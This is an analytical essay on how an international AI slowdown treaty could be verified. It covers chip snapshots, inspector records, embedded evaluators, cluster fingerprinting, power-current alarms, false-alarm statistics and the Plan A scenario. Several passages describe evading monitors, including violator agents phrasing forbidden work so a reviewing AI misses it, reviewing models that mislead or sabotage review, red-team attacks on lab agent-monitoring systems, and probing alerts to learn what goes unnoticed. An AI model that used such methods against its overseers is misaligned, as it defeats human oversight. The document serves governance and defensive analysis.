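The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack lost much of August waiting for usable data. An agreement could settle in advance which records a laboratory must keep and who may read them. Several proposals try to do this and differ mainly in how soon after the work someone reads the records.

### Snapshots from sampled chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch large forbidden training runs without monitoring them as they happen. Every AI chip would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory (the numbers that training adjusts) at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough to show how it produced the weights. Inspectors would later pick some of the chips, collect their snapshots and ask for the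 transcript behind each one. If the owner couldn't provide a transcript that accounted for the saved weights, the inspectors would have grounds to find a violation.

How many chips they have to check depends on the size of the forbidden run and how long it lasts. Suppose a run uses n chips for T days. At 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance that one of these chips holds at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−0.1T). If inspectors check a share f of all chips, then

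chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f · (1 − e^(−0.1T)))ⁿ.

| Forbidden run | Share of all chips to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 90 days | 0.23% |
| 1,000 chips for 10 days | 0.36% |
| 1,000 chips for one day | 2.4% |
| 8 chips for four days | 76% |
| 8 chips for one day | out of reach (checking every chip gives 55%) |

Shavit aims to detect a violation within one monitoring period after the run ends. With monthly inspections and a 90-day run, detection could come four months after the start, plus review time, but it would usually come much sooner. If inspectors check 0.23% of chips every month and the 1,000-chip run starts just after a visit, they have an 89% chance of catching it on the next visit, when it is a third finished. If the next visit comes only ten days into the run, the chance is 77%.

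Research by agents consists of many small jobs, which breaks the link between the length of a violation and the number of chips to check. Eight chips running for four days are often enough to develop an idea. If agents run a thousand experiments of that size, inspectors who check only 0.23% of the chips will almost certainly pick up a snapshot from at least one. Checking more chips wouldn't help much, because these snapshots reveal little. A snapshot from a huge run proves a violation because the run's size is itself the violation, whereas one from a small experiment leads only to an accurate transcript of a small experiment. The chips that run the agents hold only the weights of a finished model that the agreement may well permit. Shavit concedes that the scheme fails for small-scale training.

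### Records that inspectors can ask for

Inspectors need records of the research itself to judge small jobs. One of the 28 mechanisms Scher catalogues would require a laboratory to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of what its chips were running, and to give inspectors the items they request. Scher thinks governments would accept this more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but that it gives weaker evidence. Both judgments seem right because the laboratory itself writes the records and hands them over.

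A signed code ledger would let inspectors detect whether a laboratory has altered its old code before handing it over. Whenever an engineer or an AI agent changes the code, the laboratory computes a fingerprint of the new version, signs it and sends it to the inspectors. They can't read the code from the fingerprint, but if they ask for the code six months later, they can check that it matches. The laboratory can still leave code out of the ledger, so inspectors would have to compare the ledger with the programs that the chips ran.

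The detection delay here has no fixed length, because inspectors can send a request on any day but first need a reason to ask. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Governments are probably reluctant because a request amounts to an accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this by choosing some requests at random every week, so that being chosen wouldn't imply suspicion.

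A tip from an insider could also give inspectors a reason to investigate. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective tools against secret projects, and cites the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a project in which AI agents do the research has few employees who could report it.

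Another of Scher's mechanisms could prevent the most dangerous part of a violation. Anyone who wants to train a model on a large monitored cluster would submit the code, and reviewers would check it for relevant methods that weren't known before. A violator could still develop ideas on a few hidden chips for months, but it would have to show them to the reviewers to use such a cluster. If the review comes before the run, that stage has no detection delay, because reviewers can block the run. This doesn't work for large secret data centres, which Scher regards as the hardest problem of all.

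### Inspectors who stay

Scher suggests placing full-time resident inspectors at the laboratories most likely to break an agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the United States since 1978 to observe daily operations.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further by proposing whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside laboratories and data centres in the other country. They would have read-only access to messages, worklogs, code and data on chip use, and could question employees and examine hardware. In effect, they would see what the company's head of security sees. Most of the records already exist, because companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI systems.

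On-site inspectors might notice some things within a day, such as an unannounced cluster or a team that suddenly stops coming to meetings. But forbidden work that agents do alongside thousands of permitted tasks would go unnoticed until somebody reached the right record.

The usual objection to inspections is espionage. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal most of these secrets anyway, because employees change jobs, publish, and discuss breakthroughs on the company's chat system, and intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. That may be true, but inspections could still make secrets leak faster. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, if inspectors doubled the flow of knowledge from leader to follower, the response window at the start would shrink from 12 months to between eight and nine. A leader would therefore want much better detection in return for admitting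 inspectors.

AI Frontiers proposes searching for undeclared projects by comparing the chips manufacturers have sold with the chips laboratories declare, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check. This should work for large data centres, but a cluster of eight chips is far too small to show up in satellite images or electricity use.

### What laboratories have tried so far

A limited version of resident inspection now exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The first of his three steps is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as an outside team with continuing, employee-like access that checks whether the company follows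 its own safety practices, reports incidents and helps assess how models are trained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, organisations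 such as the biosecurity group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture with METR. These exceptions may be tolerable in a review of safety practices, but they would matter in a treaty that copied the arrangement. A better architecture is one of the things forbidden research would produce, so an inspector would have to see those details. A laboratory could also hide its research by having a friendly company do the work as a paying customer, since the records would then be customer data.

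Outside review of documents has been slow. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research, and published the result on 8 May. The review of the same part of the August report appeared on 5 November, according to METR's list of publications. Even counting from the end of February and the end of August, each review took more than nine weeks. The reviewers had no deadline, and most of the second review probably predates the new access, so these delays are weak evidence about what embedded evaluators can achieve, though better evidence about what happens without them. An auditor who waits for a laboratory's report and then spends nine weeks reviewing it can't provide a finding within a five-week response window.

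In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several companies, METR recommended regular outside assessment for the whole industry but said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi still calls the standards that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

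None of this gives a foreign government any access. Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development.

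### Whether people are enough

AI Frontiers claims that inspectors could verify even a ban on autonomous AI research "without needing a single new invention". If so, nobody would have to wait for better chip security. How far this is true depends on how much the inspectors have to read.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He thinks employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a small team will spend most of its time just keeping up with them.

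Agents can produce text much faster than inspectors can read it. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so six inspectors who did nothing else would read 720,000 words a day. If one agent writes 40 words a second around the clock, it produces about 3.5 million words a day, nearly five times as much.

The team doesn't have to read everything, though. Suppose the record of a typical task is 20,000 words long, so the team can read 36 a day. Suppose also that it picks them at random and always recognises a forbidden task when it sees one. If 1% of the agents' tasks are forbidden, the team needs between six and seven working days for a 90% chance of finding one. If one task in a thousand is forbidden, it needs 64 working days, or about 13 weeks. Human readers can therefore catch a laboratory that uses a large part of its agents for forbidden research,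 in time for most response windows. Smaller violations take longer to find and could still be serious, because even a thousandth of a frontier developer's chips might one day run thousands of automated researchers.

AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors have AI agents search the records and pass on any that look suspicious. This could make detection much faster. Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, 100 of them forbidden, and the reviewing AI flags 90% of the forbidden tasks and 1% of the others. It would pass on 1,089 records, 90 of them of forbidden tasks. Inspectors who read 36 of these would have a better than 95% chance of finding a forbidden task on the first day, instead of after 13 weeks.

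But triage works only if the violator can't fool the reviewing AI. If the violator's agents can describe forbidden work so that the reviewing AI flags it no more often than permitted work, the inspectors again need 13 weeks. According to Scher, the main difficulties are ensuring that the reviewing AI is competent, resists manipulation and doesn't sabotage the review, and proving to inspectors that the right review takes place every time. AI Frontiers suggests using the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. The company's own agents are of very little use if a government has ordered the violation. Two rival states would have to agree on an outside model that both trust, and no such model exists. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model they used had misled them, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

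The monitoring systems that whole-lab inspection would take over are also vulnerable. METR reports that one of its employees and one person from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had also found several in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. These systems catch careless agents, but relying on them against a state that has months to prepare would be rash.

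AI Frontiers itself says that people would probably be unable to oversee AI systems that were already improving each other at full speed. It proposes stopping laboratories before that point, with rules that inspectors can check without judging the purpose of the research. The rules could limit how long agents work without a person, limit the chips that a company uses to run models internally, and bar agents from starting training runs. An inspector can check the last rule by looking up who launched each run. An engineer could still approve whatever the agents propose, but anyone reading the log could notice this the same evening. For example, an engineer who approved 200 experiments in an eight-hour day spent less than two and a half minutes on each, on average.

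Under rules like these, human inspectors could plausibly be enough if a violation needs a large share of a declared laboratory's agents. If a ban depends on the purpose of each task, however, inspectors need reliable AI triage whenever the response window is only a few weeks. Triage that holds up against a hostile state would still have to be invented.

### What reviewers can see only later

Even where live alerts are available, some violations are easier to recognise months later. An agent that cleans a large collection of text may be preparing data for a search engine or for a forbidden successor model, and nobody can tell which from the task alone at the time. Once the successor exists, reviewers can trace its training data back to that job and to the person who ordered it. Similarly, notes that one OpenAI team had seen in May 2026 looked far more serious to staff after the attack in July.

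Slow changes are also hard to notice day by day. Suppose a laboratory increases the number of chips that run its internal agents by 2% a week. An alarm set for a 10% jump would not go off, yet after half a year the agents would have two-thirds more chips. It is also hard to notice when a series of small experiments, each within the limits, together test every part of a new training method. A reviewer with six months of records can compare the experiments and see the plan.

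A violator can learn from live alerts by trying something slightly suspicious, seeing whether anyone reacts, and adjusting. If nobody responds until the following year, it gets no such feedback. Shavit notes that inspectors can keep secret the tests they will later apply to stored evidence. The violator then has to prepare records that will pass checks it doesn't know about, including some not yet invented. As AI systems get better at reading logs, inspectors can also use each new one to recheck old records, much as anti-doping laboratories retest stored samples.

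A delayed audit works only if the laboratory recorded enough before anyone knew which details would matter. For text, at least, the laboratory has little reason to limit what it records, because a thousand agents writing 40 words a second all year produce about 7.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

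## Continuous attested monitoring with automatic alerts

Keeping these records takes few resources, and so does having machines check them while the agents are still writing them. Live monitoring would run these checks around the clock, so people would only have to read the alerts. This seems like a natural solution when the response window is five weeks or less, since human reviewers struggle to finish in that time. How much time it would save depends on what the machines have to recognise.

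### One workload from declaration to alert

Nobody has built a complete system, but the published designs fit together well enough to show how one would handle a single job. Suppose a laboratory declares that a cluster will spend the month running an approved coding model for its agents and won't train anything.

Ideally, the chips would produce attestations about themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But insecure chips may need replacing, and a government may not trust a rival's suppliers. Other designs therefore attach monitoring equipment outside the chip, which also works for some chips already in use.

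*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such design, with a device on every line between the data centre and the outside world. The device computes fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves, and sends only the fingerprints to the foreign verifier, while the operator keeps the data. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the operator can check that nothing else gets out. The device would delay traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, after which the operator can't replace a record with a more innocent-looking one without being detected.

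The verifier then picks some fingerprints at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends the data to a facility that both sides trust, where machines repeat the computation and report whether the result matches. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues envisage a whole data centre that both sides have checked and can use to process secrets without revealing them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the full version of MIRI's overview, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" because every party has to be confident that it won't leak.

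If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random requests have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. The verifier needs about a day to make that many requests at 3,200 a day, or three months at 35 a day. Cankaya and colleagues let the verifier choose the pace and leave the re-run itself to other work.

Repeating an hour of computation on the same number of chips should take roughly an hour. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes speeding this up by splitting the computation into blocks. Each block depends only on the states saved at its edges, so many machines can check different blocks at once. The checks allow small numerical differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

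A re-run tests whether the operator described the work truthfully, but someone still has to decide whether the work is allowed. Because a re-run happens after the original computation, the verifier needs a sensor on the running chips to get an alert during the work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a continuous monitor with automatic alarms. A current probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centres, recorded 23.4 hours of training, ordinary use of a model and idling. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, which was ordinary use and idling, then ran it on recordings from a separate day. Those recordings included bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, mixed in with declared use. Every second, the detector assessed the latest five seconds, and it raised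 an alarm if three of five successive assessments looked unlike the declared work. It caught all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

People then have to confirm the alert. Kimpson compares an alert to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation, because the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. The experiment didn't include such an investigation, so it didn't measure how long one would take.

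| Stage | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the fingerprint | 10–100 milliseconds | Design (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Asking for a sample | Whatever the verifier chooses | Design (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Re-running the sample | About as long as the original work, or less if machines share it | Estimate; no measured time |
| Noticing undeclared training | 3 seconds | Measurement on one chip (Kimpson) |
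| Confirming the alert | No measured time for a treaty alert; 28 days for the Hugging Face review | Nearest real case (Wijk and colleagues) |

The automated steps could finish within hours, so the detection delay depends mostly on the step in the last row, which varies greatly in length with the kind of alert.

### Facts and meaning

Some alerts concern simple facts, such as a chip that has failed to send its report, a loaded model whose fingerprint isn't on the approved list, or a cluster that should be answering requests but is drawing current in the pattern of a training run. A program can detect each of these by comparing a measurement with a declaration. There is little to argue about afterwards because, for example, the operator can either produce the missing report or not. If inspectors already live near the site, they could look at the machine the same day.

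Deciding whether to issue an alert that an agent is doing forbidden research requires interpreting its work. Suppose an agent rewrites a small program so that a chip multiplies matrices 5% faster. The change makes it cheaper both to serve customers and to train a successor model. Whether it breaks the treaty depends on who asked for it, what the other agents are doing that week and how the treaty defines AI research. A classifier can estimate the probability of a violation from the agent's text, but a person then has to read the surrounding tasks and hear the laboratory's explanation, and two honest reviewers may still disagree.

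Even a factual alert can provide less information than people would like. Kimpson's alarm shows only that work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did work unrelated to AI, because that work wasn't in the declaration. It also flagged a training run that discarded every change to the model, so the model learned nothing. An agreement could address this by making any undeclared work a violation. The alarm would then come close to establishing a violation, but laboratories would have to declare all work in advance, and honest mistakes would count as breaches.

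A current sensor would also miss most automated research, because the agents are using a finished model, which is the activity the laboratory in the example declared. The sensor would detect only experiments that involve training, and only if these run on monitored chips. It would therefore suit a rule like the one AI Frontiers proposed, which bars agents from starting training runs. Enforcing a ban on the research itself would require a monitor that reads what the agents write.

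Negotiators who want fast alerts therefore have to write rules that a machine can check, and accept that such rules limit research only indirectly. Baker and colleagues warn that even if states could perfectly verify that a training run stayed below a limit, they would still need a separate analysis to tell whether the limit addresses the danger.

### Seventy-two false alarms a day

Suppose a laboratory has 30,000 agents at work. (OpenAI had tens of thousands running on a single test in July 2026.) A classifier scores each agent once an hour and wrongly flags one permitted hour in 10,000, which would be very good for a judgment about meaning. The result is

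30,000 × 24 / 10,000 = 72 false alarms a day.

An agent that writes 40 words a second produces 144,000 words in the flagged hour, more than an inspector can read in a day. Reading everything behind the 72 alerts would take about 86 inspectors. In practice they would look at the suspicious passages first, but they would often need the surrounding text to judge whether the work was innocent.

Even with these false alarms, monitoring may catch very little. Suppose the scores of permitted hours follow a bell curve, and the scores of forbidden hours follow the same curve shifted up by 0.32 of a standard deviation. A forbidden hour then scores higher than a permitted one only 59% of the time. A threshold set to flag one permitted hour in 10,000 would flag about three forbidden hours in 10,000. An agent that did forbidden research day and night would work for about 125 days, on average, before its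 first alert. By then, a violator with a breakout time of a few weeks would have finished.

Sensors on chips have the same problem of scale. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 a day. That rate is based on a single false alarm, which Kimpson acknowledges is far too little to establish it. On a chip in use, the monitor raised no false alarms in just under half an hour, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. A monitor that seems to raise few false alarms on one chip may still be unusable in a data centre unless it combines evidence across chips or over time.

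### What fewer false alarms cost in days

Judging each hour separately wastes information, because a hundred slightly odd hours in a row can be strong evidence of a change even when one odd hour is weak evidence. Statisticians study this problem as quickest-change detection, which means noticing a change in a stream of measurements as soon as possible while limiting how often false alarms occur.

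The standard method keeps a running total for each agent. Every hour, the monitor divides the likelihood of that hour's score under forbidden work by its likelihood under permitted work, and adds the logarithm of the result to the total. The total therefore rises when the score is more likely under forbidden work and falls when it is less likely. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it drops below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h.

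While the work is permitted, the total tends to fall, and lucky streaks carry it up to h only about once every e^h hours. To get an average time γ between false alarms, the designer therefore sets h to about ln(γ). Once forbidden work begins, the total rises by an average of D per hour, where D measures how much information one hour's score carries about the difference. So

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

The bell curves above give D = 0.32²/2, or about 0.05. One false alarm a year means γ = 8,760 hours, and ln(8,760)/0.05 is 182 hours, or 7.6 days.

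| Accepted false alarms | Hours between false alarms for each agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One a year, from a single agent | 8,760 | 7.6 days |
| One a century, from a single agent | 876,000 | 11.4 days |
| 72 a day, from 30,000 agents | 10,000 | 7.7 days |
| One a year, from all 30,000 agents | 263 million | 16.2 days |
| One a century, from all 30,000 agents | 26 billion | 20.0 days |

Adding up the evidence cuts the delay from 125 days to under eight, with the same 72 false alarms a day. Waiting another eight and a half days reduces the false alarms to one a year. The extra wait is this short because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ.

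A weaker signal takes much longer to detect. If the violator's agents describe their work more cleverly and halve the gap between the two curves, D falls to a quarter of its previous value. At one false alarm a year across the whole fleet, the delay rises from 16 days to 65. Even a 16-day delay followed by a two-week review only just fits into a five-week response window, and it would overrun a three-week window even if the review took only a week. For alerts based on meaning, "real-time" verification could take about as long as a well-run audit.

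Larger violations are easier to detect. If 1,000 of the 30,000 agents switch to forbidden research at once, the average score of the whole fleet moves enough to give D = 1.7 per hour, so the monitor can detect the switch without identifying which agents made it. With one false alarm a year, detection takes about five hours. If 100 agents switch, the average moves a tenth as much, D is a hundred times smaller, and the same method takes about 22 days.

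All these figures are close to a best case. They assume that an agent's hourly scores are independent of each other and of other agents' scores. They also assume that the violation starts suddenly and continues without a break, that γ is large, and that the designers know how scores are distributed for both permitted and forbidden research. The last assumption is the weakest, since nobody has a large collection of forbidden research to learn from.

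Permitted work also changes. When a laboratory starts a new project, thousands of scores may shift at once, and the fleet average would trigger a false alarm. Kimpson saw drift even on one chip. A detector fitted to about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When the recordings of declared work left out idling, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time that the chip idled. Waiting longer doesn't fix these errors, because the running total keeps rising. People have to keep updating the monitor's model of normal work, and a violator would want to influence those updates.

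A monitor that raises no alarms can be worse than one that raises false alarms, because it may be missing hidden training. Kimpson found that this could happen when recordings of the declared work were faulty. Verifiers therefore need to run their own training occasionally and check whether the monitor flags it. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch hidden training, since in one case it still recognised open training but missed hidden training.

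### How ready the equipment is

In September 2026, David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Donald Trump, said of a slowdown agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was largely right about the present. Harack and colleagues rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in computing as "no" today and only "maybe" after the same effort.

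Scher and Thiergart likewise write that the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of research. They find it especially promising to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, which could, for instance, compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the work is still at the pilot stage.

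Experts disagree about whether hardware checks between states will ever be good enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reports estimates from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Recent chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data and see only the result. The board doubts that confidential computing would be secure against every state.

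Baker and colleagues respond to such doubts by describing six layers of verification, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical ones until research has advanced a good deal.

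Some of that research has started. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of H200s and re-runs their work. Another firm, Lucid Computing, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are stronger evidence than a developer's own demonstration. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so it has an interest in being optimistic about it. It also hosted the chip that Kimpson measured, which suggests that few people work on this.

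The fingerprinting device has been designed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single fast data-centre line. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and note that others have already built similar traffic filters that run at full speed. They want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

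Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that the about 40 people at an early workshop on verifying AI treaties mostly agreed on a minimum design, in which the operator declares its work, add-on devices record evidence and a separate secure cluster checks it. Cankaya calls the field "tiny", short of people and money, and says that mainland China hardly had a community working on treaty verification.

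In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry.

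As of late 2026, an alert that detects one chip training when it shouldn't be works on a test bench, but nobody has shown that it works across a data centre against a government trying to defeat it. Alerts that require understanding the research are further away, because they depend on the same trustworthy AI readers that human inspectors would need for triage.

One of Scher and Thiergart's ideas avoids the need for an alert. Technicians could limit the connections so that groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough to send text to users but far too slow for efficient training across many groups. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and inspectors don't have to see any code. It wouldn't stop agents from doing research or running small experiments,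 but it would make it hard to use the results to train a large new model.

### What a live feed gives away

*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay by Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, calls for attestation during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. Daley wants these because a system that discovers a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But he also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

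Daley describes a cycle of distrust. Data that prove compliance also reveal other information, such as how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

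The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 were somewhat similar. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests.

The objection applies more strongly to live monitoring than to audits. A monthly report of chip use contains one number, while hourly attestations produce about 720 a month, enough to show when each large job starts and stops. A rival can also store the feed and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected side has to assume that the data will eventually reveal more than it does now.

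Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. However, it wouldn't necessarily hide how many proofs a laboratory sends and when.

Daley proposes that the monitoring channels separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says that whether this can work against a hostile state is "conjecture", but a simple version seems feasible. The sensor could keep its measurements on site, send any alert at once, and otherwise send a single "no alert" message each day. The rival would learn almost nothing on a quiet day, and real alerts would arrive as fast as before. However, the rival would have to trust a sensor it can't look into continuously,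 so both sides would have to inspect the design and the installation beforehand.

No such design helps if one side doesn't want to give warning. Daley assumes that both governments value warning, and concedes that a leader who expects a large and lasting advantage would have no reason to take part.

### When an alert is wrong

A government that believes its rival could be weeks from a decisive lead might respond to an alert by restarting its own programme before confirming the violation. A faulty sensor could then start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Short breakout times make this more likely because they leave less time to check. In Gan's model, even a 10% risk of a false accusation noticeably raised the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

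Making false alarms very rare adds little delay. Suppose a genuine violation happens once in 20 years and the monitor always catches it. With one false alarm a year, 20 out of 21 alarms are false, and a government would be foolish to act on one alone. Reducing false alarms to one a century makes five out of six alarms genuine and, by the formula, adds 3.8 days of delay. This is probably worth it unless the response window is very short, although the violator also gets those days.

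It also helps if the first response is mild, because errors would do more damage under a rule that shut down chips automatically. The operator could have a day to explain, followed by a closer inspection, and penalties would begin only after that. Daley suggests graduated consequences of this kind, from enhanced inspection to the loss of market access.

The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry questions about alerts. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions. These staff could sort alerts before any reach a minister.

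A less dramatic danger is that nobody acts on an alert, as happened in June 2026 when OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed one. People who see 72 false alarms a day will learn to dismiss them even faster, and a genuine alarm will look much like the false ones.

### Chips that nobody declared

Live monitoring covers only the chips that have monitors. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones. Network taps and power sensors help with the known sites, but states have to find hidden ones by other means, such as inspections, supplier information, satellite images and intelligence.

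Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. They also expect violators to split a forbidden run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so monitors may have to cover fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues plan for the same possibility. But Baker and colleagues only consider uses of thousands of chips for several months, so a project with eight hidden chips falls far outside their scope.

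Sensors on declared chips don't shorten the time it takes to detect a project run on hidden chips, which depends on tips, spies and chip counts. The case for live monitoring is that it closes off the large declared clusters, which a violator with few hidden chips would need to test its ideas at scale and train the final model. A fast alert could then matter a great deal. If better methods have cut the final training run from 13 weeks to nine days, an audit two weeks after the start comes after the model is finished, whereas an alert on the first day leaves eight days to respond. Even eight days may not be enough, since OpenAI needed at least ten to shut down its own research models.

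## Plan A and other ways to gain time

The parties can also meet the timing condition without faster detection. They can lengthen the breakout time by stopping earlier or giving up chips, or shorten the response time by deciding beforehand how they will respond to a finding.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. Instead they sign an agreement in 2029, let AI systems match top human experts in the early 2030s, and pause from 2035 to 2040. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If alignment remains unsolved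 in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

The two countries wouldn't have to trust each other. Each would put nearly all its AI chips into "white sites", data centres that the other side's auditors can enter, and auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips go there too. According to *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's account of the plan, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are open to audit, and China would know where almost all of America's are. Each side would install devices in the other's data centres to enforce the training pause. Research would be public, so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough. Each country would also keep its newest computers where the other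 could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing the chips it needed to profit from the breach.

Tracking chips lengthens the breakout time a lot, even if some chips are missed. If a violator uses only the missing 1.5%, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the project runs at √0.015, or 12%, of the speed it would reach with all the country's chips. A year of ordinary progress would then take about 42 weeks instead of just over five. But if the country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a large training run.

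Plan A leaves little breakout time on the declared chips once the pause begins. The permitted systems would be as good as top experts, and vast numbers of them would be doing alignment research. A government that told them to make AI more capable instead would start with fully automated research. As chips accumulated during the pause, it could move faster, leaving less time to respond. Monitors would have to distinguish alignment research from forbidden research by judging what the work means, which is slow and produces false alarms. Plan A gains ten years, but it therefore depends on disabling a violator's chips within days.

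The plan also depends on a schedule. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary on a technology site, gives one to two years for developing the verification equipment and about ten years before untrackable chips become practical. If those ten years start with the agreement, they end in 2039, a year before the pause does. Consumer chips could become a problem earlier. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, explains that if production of these chips were on course to double, the plan would cap output with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

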